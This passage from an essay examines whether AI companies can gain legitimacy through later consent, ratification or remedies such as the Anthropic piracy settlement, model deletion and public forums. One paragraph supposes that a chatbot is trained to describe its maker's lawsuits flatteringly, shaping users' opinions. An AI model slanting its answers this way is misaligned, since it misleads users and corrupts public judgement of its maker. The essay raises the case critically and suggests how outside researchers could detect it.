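Both also control much of the information others use to judge them. Perry notes that the Chinese party forbids public discussion of its historical mistakes. *The Sichuan Earthquake and the Heavenly Mandate* (Schneider and Hwang, 2014) studies how officials and others presented the response to the 2008 earthquake as evidence of the party's leadership and benevolent rule. Meanwhile, the police detained activists who were investigating why so many schools had collapsed. An AI company has much milder means, but it can publish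 the tests its model does well on and withhold details of its training data.

AI companies, like governments that rest on results, have to keep delivering. Nadella's warning about losing social permission resembles the Zhou idea that a king who ruled badly could lose the right to rule. Success may not make a company safe either. Hardly anyone demanded a say in chatbots when few people used them, but now that AI is so widespread, it is much easier to argue that the public should help govern it. This is a version of Huntington's dilemma, in which success can also weaken a government's claim to rule, though it is too early to know whether the demand for a say in AI will grow.

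The differences matter just as much. A one-party state bans its competitors and makes leaving hard, while a dissatisfied AI user can switch to a competitor, though that option helps only customers.

Courts are a more important difference between AI companies and these governments. Anthropic had to answer to a judge for its library of pirated books, and the public knows many of the details because authors could sue, whereas Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party. This difference is relevant when a regulator hears a company compared to a dictatorship, because the company's critics have already won some of their cases.

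The biggest difference is that AI companies can't use force, such as jailing people. Gerschewski (2013), in *The three pillars of stability*, argues that autocracies last through legitimation, repression and co-optation. Co-optation means tying potentially troublesome people to the government, often by giving them benefits. AI companies can still offer money to a town or a publisher, and it is sometimes hard to tell whether they are buying silence or paying a fair price.

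People probably answer surveys about AI companies more honestly than surveys about governments, because companies have no police. Americans risk nothing by telling a pollster that they distrust AI companies, and many say they do. Fear therefore can't explain away either the distrust they report or the satisfaction that users report. People may be less frank about AI at work if their employer has just spent a great deal on it.

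All this makes companies less dangerous than dictatorships, but it also gives them a weaker excuse for not asking permission. A dictator who honestly asked for it might lose everything he had, while an AI company that asked authors would mostly have risked paying more and launching later.

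## Test whether later approval can stand in for consent

Suppose an AI company copies a novel without asking, then writes to the novelist three years later, explains exactly what it did and asks whether she minds. She uses the company's chatbot every day and, under no pressure, replies that she is glad her book helped to make it.

The company may go on using the book because she has now agreed to that, and she can drop any demand for money. It is less clear whether her agreement changes the moral status of the original copying. If it does, companies could copy first and get permission later, and a defender could answer complaints about the past by pointing to people's approval today.

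### Approving of what has already happened

Philosophers call later approval that stands in for consent "subsequent consent". They first argued about it in connection with paternalism, or overriding people's wishes for their own good. In 1972 Gerald Dworkin suggested that parents who restrict a child are betting that the child will later see they were right. A girl who hates her swimming lessons at seven may welcome them at twenty. Dworkin called this later approval "future-oriented consent" (quoted in Chwang 2009, *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*).

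Donald VanDeVeer objected that people keep a right until they give it up. If the novelist gave up her right three years after the company copied her book, she still had it at the time of the copying. Later approval could remove an earlier right only if causes worked backwards in time. He also imagined a gang that knocks you out on your way to catch a plane, which then explodes in the air. You would be very glad to have missed it, but the gang would still have wronged you.

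Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, reports a similar argument about property by Tziporah Kasachkoff. She argued that theft stays theft even if the owner later approves, because the owner can't turn it into borrowing. Gunderson adds that rights would protect people very little if everyone had to wait to see whether the owner would approve. Kasachkoff also asked what to say about someone who is grateful at first, then regrets what happened, then changes his mind again.

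Chwang thinks philosophers gave up on subsequent consent too soon. His defence has five steps:

1. Consent given beforehand can make an act permissible that would otherwise wrong someone. Everyone in the debate accepts this.
2. What matters in such consent is an attitude that Chwang calls not minding. A person who doesn't mind gives up her right to demand compensation or press charges.
3. She can have the same attitude after the act.
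4. The objections to later consent have counterparts for earlier consent, and nobody rejects earlier consent because of them.
5. Later consent can therefore make an act permissible too.

The second step is to separate consent from gratitude. You can consent to a friend's choice of restaurant while wishing you were going somewhere else, and you can be glad about something without consenting to it. Chwang imagines a prankster who throws your bag into a river just after a poisonous scorpion has crawled into it, unknown to either of you. You would be relieved, but you could still make him pay for the bag. So Chwang agrees with Kasachkoff that gratitude is not consent. A novelist who loves her chatbot but still wants the company to pay for her book has not consented, even on a theory this favourable to the company.

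Chwang defends the fourth step by answering objections to it. If someone dies before she can approve, the rightness of the act seems to depend on luck. But luck can also interfere with earlier consent, for instance when someone tricks a surgeon into believing that a patient agreed. People can change their minds before an act as well as after it. A mad scientist could brainwash his victims into approving afterwards, but he could also brainwash them into agreeing beforehand. Rape is the hardest case, because a victim's later attitude does not excuse the rapist. Chwang replies that sex needs special rules, under which a refusal at the time outweighs consent given earlier or later.

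Chwang's defence is most convincing when there is no time to ask and good reason to expect approval. In an example from Mill, a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge, and an officer, with no time to warn him, pulls him back. Chwang is also thinking of medical research on emergency patients who can't be asked. In a more trivial case, a graduate student cited a draft of Chwang's article before asking permission, and he consented afterwards.

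Sun (2025), in *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?*, replies with the case of a patient who needs surgery on a broken nose and refuses any cosmetic work. The surgeon, who is good at predicting what patients will like, does the cosmetic work anyway, and the patient loves his new nose. Sun thinks the surgeon seriously wronged him. Chwang could answer that the patient is merely pleased, so in Sun's second version the patient is upset, but not enough to press charges, and after a few years he no longer minds. Chwang's theory seems to imply that the surgeon did nothing wrong, which is hard to believe. Sun writes only about people's bodies, though, and thinks different rules may apply to property such as a book.

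Another difficulty matters more for AI. Chwang allows us to judge an act either by what the person acting had good reason to expect or by what actually happened. If expectations count, he accepts that the consent itself gives no authority, because the authority comes entirely from the justified expectation. Later agreement from some authors then doesn't help a company that had no good reason to expect it. If actual events count, the company could copy two novels on the same afternoon and wrong only one of the novelists, because the other wrote to approve three years later.

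Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, argues for a similar reason that no one can consent to past conduct. People who want to respect each other's wishes have to be able to find out those wishes before they act. They couldn't do that if a later change of mind could make their conduct right or wrong.

The novelist's approval seems to end her complaint without showing that she never had one. That makes it more like forgiveness than consent, because forgiving someone implies that they did something wrong.

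Some authors may have been happy about the training from the start, without the company knowing. Renzo describes a father who sees on a security camera that his estranged son is about to take money from his car, and decides to let him have it. Renzo thinks the son does not violate his father's consent, but may still owe him an apology because he took no account of what his father wanted. By similar reasoning, a company that copied willing authors' books without checking may owe them an apology even if it did not violate their consent.

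Later approval does even less to justify imposing a grave risk. A drunk driver's passengers may thank him for getting them home safely, but if he had crashed, they might not have been alive to complain. Likewise, a company that risks everybody's lives can receive their approval later only if they survive, so that approval would be poor evidence that the company was right to take the risk.

### What people would have said

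A defender may argue instead that the authors would have agreed at the time if someone had asked them. The usual objection to this appeal to hypothetical consent comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. *Hypothetical Consent and Justification* (Stark, 2000) quotes his remark that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". The reasons I would have agreed to a rule may also be good reasons to enforce it against me, but my imaginary agreement adds nothing to them.

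Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, accepts that this is a serious problem and divides it in two. First, hypothetical consent seems no better a substitute for actual consent than hypothetical water is for real water when someone is thirsty. Second, it seems to add nothing to the justification for acting. An unconscious patient would agree to a blood transfusion because she wants to live, and that desire already seems a sufficient reason to give her one.

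Enoch answers the second worry by comparing consent with solubility. Several physical structures can make a substance soluble in water. If any of them would have the same effect on a plant, the substance's solubility best explains that effect, and the particular structure doesn't matter. Similarly, the patient might have agreed because she fears death, loves her family or wants to finish a philosophy paper. The doctor may not need to know which, as long as she would have agreed.

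Whether the comparison with water is fair depends on why people need consent. Enoch compares two unconscious patients who would both refuse a transfusion. One is a Christian Scientist who would refuse because of a faith central to her life. The other is terrified of needles and sees the fear as something to overcome. Enoch thinks giving the transfusion to the Christian Scientist is clearly more troubling.

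His explanation is that consent protects both what he calls nonalienation, which means living in line with one's own deepest commitments, and sovereignty, which means having the final say. Asking what the Christian Scientist would have said is a way to respect her deepest commitments. But suppose Enoch's daughter worries about his health and refuses to pass him the salt. No deep commitment of his is at stake, but it is his dinner, and it would be useless to tell him that he would choose differently in other circumstances. Similarly, a dictator who governed in line with everyone's deepest commitments would still deny them the final say. Enoch concludes that hypothetical consent can sometimes satisfy the concern for nonalienation but not the one for sovereignty.

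The decision to license a novel looks like a matter of sovereignty. Enoch mentions the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil's example of a colleague who would gladly lend you a book if you asked, but would resent your borrowing it without asking. Many authors may feel the same way about training AI on their books. Unlike the unconscious patients, they could also have answered if asked.

Hypothetical consent is more helpful for old web pages whose owners nobody can trace. Someone who posted instructions for mending a washing machine under a false name in 2009 probably wouldn't mind a chatbot passing them on. A pacifist who posted essays against war might object strongly if a company used them to train a military system. Considering what these people would have said can help a company avoid the worst uses, but it isn't the same as having their permission.

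Defenders sometimes add conditions, saying for example that authors would have agreed if they had been rational and had understood how much good AI would do. Enoch is wary of such conditions in politics, because asking what a rational person would accept may just be asking what there is good reason to accept. If so, the defender is again arguing from AI's benefits.

### Using a product as a way of agreeing

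As Stark points out, tacit consent is a kind of actual consent that people give through their actions. A man who sits down in a barber's chair and lets the barber start has agreed to a haircut. Conduct usually counts as consent only if the person knows what he is agreeing to, has a real chance to refuse, and can refuse without undue hardship.

Hume argued that most governments began in force. He also used conditions like these to argue against the idea that people consent to a government by staying in the country. He thought a man could give tacit consent only if he believed that the matter depended on his choice. Hume argued that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages is not free to leave. He compared the peasant to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and would have to jump into the ocean to get off. Staying on the ship doesn't mean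 that the man consents to the captain's authority. Hume's best example of tacit consent was a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler and its laws.

An insurance clerk's manager might tell her to write all her letters with a chatbot. She knows she is using it, but nobody has told her how its maker trained it, and she can refuse only by resigning. Losing a job is not as bad as drowning, and if other insurers let their clerks write their own letters, she could look for work there. If every insurer requires a chatbot, her situation is much closer to that of Hume's peasant. In either case, the chatbot's maker counts her as a weekly user, but her use shows only that she wants to keep her job.

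The company could reply that it didn't force her. *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026), by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, discusses a patient who signs a consent form because her family has threatened to cut her off. The surgeon didn't make the threat, but he does wrong if he knows about it and operates anyway. An employer is usually entitled to choose its staff's tools, so the clerk's manager has not behaved like that family. Still, a company that knows employers require its product can't treat every user as willing.

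A subscriber at home may be more like Hume's foreigner. If she has read about the pirated books, considered the alternatives and decided to pay anyway, she has probably consented to the terms the company clearly showed her. Her consent might cover training on her own conversations, if the company also gave her an easy way to decline, but not training on someone else's novel.

### Adopting an act that nobody authorised

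In the law of agency, which covers people (agents) who act on behalf of others (principals), approval can apply retroactively. Suppose a gallery assistant buys a painting for the owner without her authority. When the owner finds out, she can ratify, or adopt, the purchase, and the law will then treat it as if she had authorised it all along.

VanDeVeer's puzzle about time doesn't arise here, because courts can treat the assistant as though he had authority without pretending that he had it. But the conditions are strict. DeMott explains in *Ratification* that the principal must know all the material facts and approve the particular act. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *4.7 Ratification*, requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" by someone with full knowledge of the relevant events. A California ruling quoted in Justia's *CACI No. 3710. Ratification* also requires that the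 person who ratifies had the power to authorise the act, and that the other person presented himself as her agent.

A dispute over an unlawful text advertisement shows how these conditions work. The plaintiff argued that three lenders and two marketing companies had ratified the message, which another firm had sent. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third of Agency* (2018) reports that the court disagreed. Four of the five could not have ratified the message because the sender was not their agent and had not claimed to be. The fifth had an agency relationship with the sender, but it didn't know about the violation or have information that would have led a reasonable person to investigate.

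DeMott says courts may infer that a principal ratified an agent's act if she kept the benefits, but she can answer that she didn't know how the agent had obtained them or that she had a separate right to them. In one case, a lawyer settled an injured client's claim for $25,000 without permission and ran off with the money. The client recovered $25,000 from a fund that compensates victims of dishonest lawyers. The other driver's insurer argued that the client had ratified the settlement by keeping this payment. The court refused to decide this without more facts, since nothing in the paperwork indicated that accepting the money would ratify anything. By the same reasoning, an author who accepts compensation for a pirated book has not necessarily approved of the piracy.

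AI users would meet few of these conditions, while a legislature could meet most of them:

| Condition | AI users | Legislature |
|---|---|---|
| The company acted, or claimed to act, on their behalf | No, it acted for itself | No, unless the government commissioned the work |
| They had the power to authorise the act | Only for matters such as their own data | Often, within constitutional limits |
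| They know the material facts | Seldom | Possibly, if it makes companies disclose them |
| They approve the particular act | Ordinary use leaves this unclear | Yes, if a statute describes the act |
| They show approval by keeping the benefits | Weak evidence, since many have paid for them or can't avoid them | Weak evidence, since it can't hand back benefits the public has already had |

In the strict legal sense, neither could ratify what the companies did. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines an agent as someone who agrees to act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and AI companies never worked for the public on those terms. But the other conditions for ratification are also sensible tests of moral approval. A legislature could require companies to reveal what they had copied, hear from the authors, and then pass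 a law stating exactly what it permitted.

Approval might still come too late to be freely given. DeMott explains that a principal sometimes ratifies an act only to avoid a bigger loss. For example, if an agent lends out the principal's money without permission and the borrower goes bankrupt, US law lets the principal claim what is left in the bankruptcy without giving up her claim against the agent. Likewise, if Congress let an AI system keep running because hospitals had come to rely on it, that decision would protect patients but wouldn't excuse the company for building the system without permission.

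A legislature can also abolish people's claims after the event. British forces destroyed Burmah Oil's installations in Burma in 1942 to keep them from the Japanese army. The House of Lords ruled in 1964 that the government owed compensation, but Parliament responded with the War Damage Act 1965, which retroactively removed the right to it. The company lost its legal claim without consenting to the loss, and it could still reasonably complain of unfairness. A law that retroactively excused AI companies would leave authors with the same complaint.

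One person's approval cannot waive another person's claim, so users cannot forgive a company on authors' behalf. As Renzo says, I can't consent to your taking someone else's car unless the owner has authorised me to. Even if a billion users forgave a company for anything it had done to them, a novelist who had not forgiven it would still have the same complaint.

### Approval that the system itself produced

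People who hide their opinions out of fear, as many in China seem to, have not approved of anything. The British philosopher Bernard Williams worried that people may also sincerely accept a power because it has shaped what they think. His critical theory principle, in the posthumous collection *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005), is that people's acceptance of a justification doesn't count if the coercive power being justified produced it. Suppose a ruling caste runs the schools and teaches everyone else that they deserve to be poor. If they believe it, their belief is no evidence that the caste has a right to rule.

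The principle applies most directly to systems that governments use to make decisions about people, since AI companies mostly don't coerce anyone. But the reasoning behind it also applies to these companies. If a company can get people to approve of it whether or not it has behaved well, their approval is not evidence that it has.

People may approve of an AI system because they have come to depend on it. Suppose an accounts department has used one for five years, and the firm has dismissed everyone who knew how to do the work by hand. The remaining staff say they approve of the system because they couldn't manage without it. They are right that they couldn't, but their approval is a product of the dependence, so it can't show that the firm was right to create that dependence.

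A company could also influence opinion more directly, because it decides how its chatbot answers questions about the company. Suppose it trained the chatbot to describe its lawsuits in a flattering way, and users who had relied on those descriptions told a pollster that the company had behaved well. The poll would partly measure the effects of the training. Outside researchers could check for this by comparing how a chatbot describes its maker with how it describes competitors in similar trouble.

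One reply is that all approval has causes. Parents and teachers shape children's values, and a baker causes his customers' approval by baking good bread. If any influence were enough to discredit an opinion, no opinion would count. Williams knew that the hard part was deciding what it means for a power to have "produced" someone's acceptance.

Pettigrew suggests looking at how people came to have their preferences. In one example, Holt never wanted children but has one under heavy pressure from society and a partner, then comes to value being a parent while raising the child. Pettigrew thinks that if Holt later agrees to a second child, this consent is fully effective, because Holt's preferences changed through close attention to what parenthood is like. He contrasts Holt with someone who agrees to dangerous surgery because films, schools and parents have all taught her that only productive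 lives have value. Although she can think for herself, she has hardly any other ideas to draw on.

The distinction applies well to AI. After six months of comparing the chatbot's letters with her own, the insurance clerk may decide that the chatbot's are better. Although her employer made her use it, her opinion of the letters deserves some weight because she has examined them closely. But her opinion is no guide to the training data or the safety tests, which she has not seen.

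In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Williams proposed asking whether people would give up a belief if they properly understood how they had come to hold it. The experiment on pirated books, which nobody has run yet, would partly test this for AI. A regulator could extend the test by telling users how the company taught its chatbot to talk about itself. Users would need to get this information from a source other than the chatbot.

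## Choose and assess a remedy after the fact

Suppose a driver parks his lorry on your lawn for a month without asking. Paying for new turf repairs the damage but doesn't give him permission to park there next month. If you instead rent him the space, he can park there from then on, but he may still owe you for the turf. Neither payment stops him from parking on someone else's lawn without asking.

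Remedies for what AI companies did without people's agreement have three aims: repairing a past wrong, gaining authority for what continues, and preventing a repeat. A remedy can serve one of these aims well and do nothing for the others.

| Remedy | Makes good a past wrong | Gives authority to continue | Prevents a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | Partly, for those who qualify | No, unless it includes a licence | Only if it costs more than asking would have |
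| Opt-outs | No | Weakly, since silence is not consent | Partly, for people who know about them |
| Deleting a model | Partly, by taking away what the company gained | No, it ends the use | Yes, if companies expect it |
| Payments to a town | Only if they reach those who bore the costs | Yes, if the town could have refused | Not by themselves |
| Public forums | No | Only on matters the public can decide | Only if the company has to follow the results |
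| Legislation | Only if lawmakers provide for it | Yes, within one country | Yes, if someone enforces it |

### Paying for pirated books

The largest payment so far is Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over the books it took from pirate websites. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the US District Court for the Northern District of California approved it in July 2026 in the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). It comes to about $3,000 for each of 482,460 works, and by April authors and publishers had claimed 91.3 per cent of them. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) mentions some estimates that fewer than one in ten eligible people claim in most class actions.

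The settlement is a fairly strong deterrent to piracy. It comes to about $214 for each of the more than seven million pirated copies mentioned in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge’s Approval*. At that rate, pirating a $20 book is cheaper than buying it only if the company thinks its chance of having to pay is less than about one in ten.

The settlement repaired less of the wrong because it left out so many books. A book qualified only if it had an ISBN or an ASIN, which are standard catalogue numbers, and was registered with the US Copyright Office. The registration had to be made within five years of publication, and also either before Anthropic downloaded the book or within three months of publication. These rules made it easier to prove who owned each book and to claim the fixed damages that American law provides. But they have little to do with who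 was wronged, since an unregistered novel is just as much its author's work. Several Italian publishers and others asked the judge to widen the list, and she refused. People whose books are not on it can still sue, but they would have to start a new case.

Even authors who qualified often have to share the money with their publishers, who generally get half if their contracts are still in force. Writer Beware calculates that Bloomsbury, with 14,087 titles on the list, stands to receive about $21 million. Publishers have some claim to the money, since piracy can reduce their sales too. But Writer Beware also quotes an author who got nothing for three books because the publisher never registered them, and who has to give the same publisher half the money for two others.

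The money also compensates for a narrower wrong than many people assume. Anthropic told the court that no part of the two pirate libraries was in the training data of any model it has released commercially, although the Associated Press' *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026) describes it as having trained Claude on pirated copies. If Anthropic's statement is right, it paid for downloading and keeping the books. A novelist whose book it bought, scanned and used for training gets nothing for that, because Judge Alsup had ruled that the scanning and the training were fair use.

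The payment also doesn't give Anthropic permission for anything it does next. Authors gave up claims about copying before 25 August 2025, but kept any claims about what the models produce and about later conduct. Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) contrasts this with the proposed Google Books settlement, which a court rejected in 2011 partly because authors would have given up future claims as well. The narrow terms protect authors, but Anthropic still doesn't have their agreement to future training. The company doesn't think it needs that agreement, and its deputy general counsel, Aparna Sridhar, responded to the approval by repeating that training on books is fair use.

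Some authors who objected to the settlement asked for more than money, including licensing schemes, a requirement that Claude name its sources, and the deletion of Anthropic's models. The judge replied that these requests went beyond the settlement, though Anthropic must destroy the pirated files. The owners of 1,802 works opted out to keep their right to sue, and about 100 authors and publishers have since sued. They include the Mexican novelist Laura Esquivel, whom the judge allowed to opt out late. She had suffered a stroke, and said that she couldn't understand the notice and that nobody had provided it in Spanish.

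The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement* points out that the deal also set no precedent. Other companies now know what piracy cost Anthropic, but a court could still treat them differently. Authors have also waited a long time for their money. They sued in August 2024, and the official Anthropic Copyright Settlement website gave the week of 23 November 2026 as the expected date for the first payments, about 70 per cent of each award.

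### Taking the data back

An author who objects more to the use of her book than to the lost income may want it removed from the system. The mildest option is an opt-out, which lets people refuse future copying. Since 2019, for example, European Union law has let companies copy lawfully accessible works for computer analysis unless the owner has expressly reserved that right. A newspaper can reserve this right with a machine-readable notice on its website.

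That gives the newspaper some control over its own site. It is much less useful to a novelist, who can't put a notice on a pirate website or on a fan's blog that reproduces her chapters. She also has to know that the opt-out exists. If she doesn't, the company treats her silence as agreement. If the company has already trained a model on her book, opting out comes too late for that model.

Training makes the novel hard to remove from the model. For each passage, the company's software slightly adjusts a huge number of parameters to improve the model's prediction of the next word. The next passage changes many of the same parameters. After trillions of words, no particular group of parameters holds the novel, so engineers can't simply cut it out.

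The only sure way to remove the book's influence is to retrain the model from scratch without it, which is extremely expensive for a large model. Engineers can reduce the cost by dividing the data into parts and training a separate model on each, so that they have to retrain only one. But each model then learns from less text and may perform worse. Other methods adjust the finished model until it no longer reproduces the book, but it is hard to tell whether they have removed the book's influence or only stopped the model from showing it. Even if the model still knows the plot, it may have learned it from reviews.

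Regulators have sometimes avoided this problem by ordering a company to delete the whole model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app. The commission alleged that Everalbum had misled customers about its use of face recognition and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos and the models it had developed with customers' pictures. A year later the commission required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms built on data it had collected from children without their parents' permission. WW also paid a $1.5 million penalty.

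Deletion deters better than a small fine because the company loses what it gained by skipping agreement. But it does not compensate the people in the photos, and it suits small, specialised models better than general ones. If a regulator deleted a model that hospitals and schools relied on, much of the loss would fall on people who had done nothing wrong. A company might also see its customers' dependence as protection against deletion. A regulator could instead let the current model run for a limited time and require the company to train the next one without the disputed data. This would be less disruptive because companies replace their models often, but the company would keep its profits in the meantime unless it also had to pay.

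Deletion also has to address the wrong that was done. If Anthropic's statement about its training data is correct, deleting every commercial version of Claude would not have removed any of the pirated copies.

### Paying a town

Unlike the novelist, a town that has not yet approved a data centre can still refuse. Companies have offered towns job guarantees, investment in water systems and bonuses for teachers. Paying for permission in this way is not wrong. A town that will live with the noise and water use for decades should get something in return, and its agreement can give the company real authority to build.

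The town has to know what it is agreeing to. In 2021 The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, approved a deal under which Google would pay for about $28.5 million of improvements to the water system. Residents didn't know how much water Google's existing data centres used, because the city treated the figure as a trade secret and went to court to keep it from The Oregonian. The city dropped the case in late 2022, and the records showed that Google had been using more than a quarter of the city's water. The deal may still have been a good one, but residents could hardly judge it without that figure.

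It also matters who benefits. Better pipes help everyone who shares the water supply. A job guarantee helps only those who are hired, and a data centre needs far fewer people to run than to build. Teachers may well deserve a bonus, but a bonus from the company gives a respected group a reason to support the project while the neighbours put up with the noise. It would be less worrying if the company paid ordinary taxes and the council chose to spend them on teachers. Residents could then argue about the spending at the next election, and teachers wouldn't owe their bonuses to the company.

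A payment buys silence when it is conditional on people staying quiet. The obvious case is a contract that forbids officials from discussing a project or recipients from criticising it. A yearly grant that the company can cancel at will may have the same effect, because a head teacher who needs next year's money has a reason to keep quiet about the generators. A company that wants to deal fairly can commit to the whole sum in advance, publish the contract, and pay regardless of what the recipients say.

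### What the public may decide

Payments don't give people any say in how a company develops AI, so some companies have also invited the public to take part. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help draft a constitution, a list of principles that the company uses to train an AI model. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) describes how participants proposed rules and voted on them. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results and later added one principle from the exercise, about respecting disability rights, to the constitution for its commercial models.

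The participants could therefore influence how a model behaves, but they could not decide whether Anthropic should build it, which books to train it on, how much risk to accept or when to release it. Anthropic also decided what to do with their answers. The 1,000 participants were unelected, and all were in the United States.

Other exercises have been broader but still advisory. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has worked with Meta on forums in which 1,500 people from six countries discussed chatbots and AI agents. Participants received briefing materials, talked in small groups and questioned experts. In 2025 the lab announced a similar forum on agents for several companies, including Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and PayPal. In *Let the Public Govern AI*, Siu (2025), the lab's associate director, says that the forum will tell companies what users want from agents and help them build trust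 and legitimacy. Companies can learn a lot from such a forum, but they remain free to ignore it. Even Siu, whose lab runs these forums, thinks that voluntary experiments are not enough.

Earlier interviews for the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going public* (Groves, 2023) suggest why. Twelve practitioners and experts described how AI companies involved the public through occasional projects without common standards. Staff who ran these projects lacked resources, felt cut off from product teams, and could not speak freely about commercially sensitive work. The interviews were few and took place before most of these forums, but companies' reasons for protecting their plans have hardly weakened since.

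Cohen and Suzor worry most about who sets the agenda. A company may, perhaps unintentionally, leave out the questions most likely to disrupt its business, then present agreement on the rest as public support. A majority may also overlook a harm that only a small group suffers. So people need ways to challenge a company's decisions as well as invitations to discuss them. Cohen and Suzor name three conditions for this: people must be able to organise, power must be divided so that someone can check the executives, and the public must have information that doesn't come from the company.

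A check inside a company is weak if the company can ignore it. Axon, which makes Tasers, had an ethics board, but most of its members resigned after the company failed to consult them about plans for Taser-armed drones in schools. Independent channels did better in Australia, where the government's "robodebt" scheme used automated calculations to demand money from welfare recipients, often unlawfully. Complaints, a whistleblower, journalists, class actions, an ombudsman and parliamentary inquiries all helped to expose the scheme, though none was enough alone, and a royal commission followed. A private company would be harder to investigate this way than a government, which has to answer to voters and parliament.

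### Rules that bind the companies

Courts are of limited help to people who object to a risk, because in some countries a person can't sue until she has suffered a definite injury. So legislation is probably needed to prevent companies from imposing grave risks without permission.

In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The employees know the technology well, and some of them were arguing against their employers' commercial interests. But they have no more right than their executives to authorise a risk on everyone's behalf. The government they appealed to could do so, at least for its own citizens.

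In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei proposed outside testing and a government power to block risky training. Companies building the most advanced systems would also have to assess the risks, let evaluators work inside their laboratories, and wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

The power to block training matters most here because it would let a public body refuse. The waiting period would give experts time to test a model, but two or three months is hardly enough for a legislature to decide whether it wants the next model. None of these measures would undo the copying of the novelist's book. A company could not remedy that wrong by supporting safety laws, because those laws are meant to prevent a different one.

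*AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports David Sacks's charge that the plan is "regulatory capture". Anthropic could afford rules that a smaller competitor could not, and a company that helps to write a test will probably write one it can pass. But a rule can be good even if it serves a company's interests. An established airline may welcome strict safety inspections because they keep out cheap rivals, and passengers are still safer. The charge is weaker if the rules apply only to the largest developers, if the evaluators don't depend on the companies for pay or future jobs, and if the government can reject Anthropic's own models. Lawmakers should also hear from authors, towns and smaller firms before they decide, since a law that Congress copied from Amodei would carry less authority than one it had debated and changed.

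Abiri's distinction between how companies use power and whether they have a right to hold it applies here too. A law that only made companies test more carefully would improve how they use their power. To settle whether they have a right to it, lawmakers would have to decide which systems companies may build at all.

### Winning people round afterwards

A remedy can also change how people feel about a decision without changing the decision. In *It's Not Over When It's Over?*, de Fine Licht, Agerberg and Esaiasson (2022) identified four things officials can do after an unpopular decision: announce it well, explain it, give people a say in what follows, and soften its effects. They then ran two survey experiments in Sweden about the closure of a fictional school.

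According to their Swedish summary, *Det är inte över förrän det är över* (2023), 2,911 people in the first experiment imagined that the school was in their municipality. In the second, 3,704 people imagined that their own child went there. After giving their first reaction, participants read about how the council had reached and handled its decision. In some versions, the council had told parents directly, explained how the closure would improve teaching, or let parents help decide how to carry out the closure, for instance by organising school transport. Some versions also described a dialogue with parents before the decision. Participants then rated how much they accepted the process and the decision, and how much they trusted the people responsible.

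People who imagined losing their own child's school were harder to win over, but telling parents directly, explaining the reasons and involving parents afterwards each made them more positive. A dialogue beforehand also helped, but the later steps worked with or without it.

If good communication improves people's opinion even when nobody consulted them, that is encouraging for a company that regrets not having asked. It is also somewhat alarming, because a company could skip the consultation and spend the money on communication. But the experiments measured perceived legitimacy and concerned a council that had the right to close its own school, so they do not show that a good explanation could give a company a right it never had. De Fine Licht and her colleagues also warn that a real political process differs from a written story, and parents who lose a real school may be much less forgiving.

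A right to appeal may also improve people's opinion, as it did in Martin and Waldman's surveys. Research on procedural justice, summarised in *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021), finds that the design of an appeal process matters. But in a study by Vaccaro and colleagues, cited in *AppealMod* (2023), people rated different ways of appealing against the removal of their posts as about equally fair.

An appeal can be valuable even if it changes nobody's opinion, because it can correct mistakes. Abiri wants appeals to be able to change the rule as well as the individual result. Otherwise a company could keep reinstating one author's deleted posts while deleting the same kind of post from everyone else. An appeal against a single decision also doesn't let anyone object to the system's existence.

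### Questions to ask about an offer

A regulator, a town or an author who receives an offer from a company can ask:

- Which past act is the company making good, and does the remedy reach the people it wronged?
- Did those people know the important facts, and could they have refused?
- Does the money stop if they criticise the company?
- Is the company asking for permission to continue, and from someone entitled to give it?
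- Who chose the questions that the public may answer, and must the company act on the answers?
- What will the company have to do differently next time, and who outside it can check?
- Would the remedy be worth as much to the people it is meant for if the company could never mention it in public?
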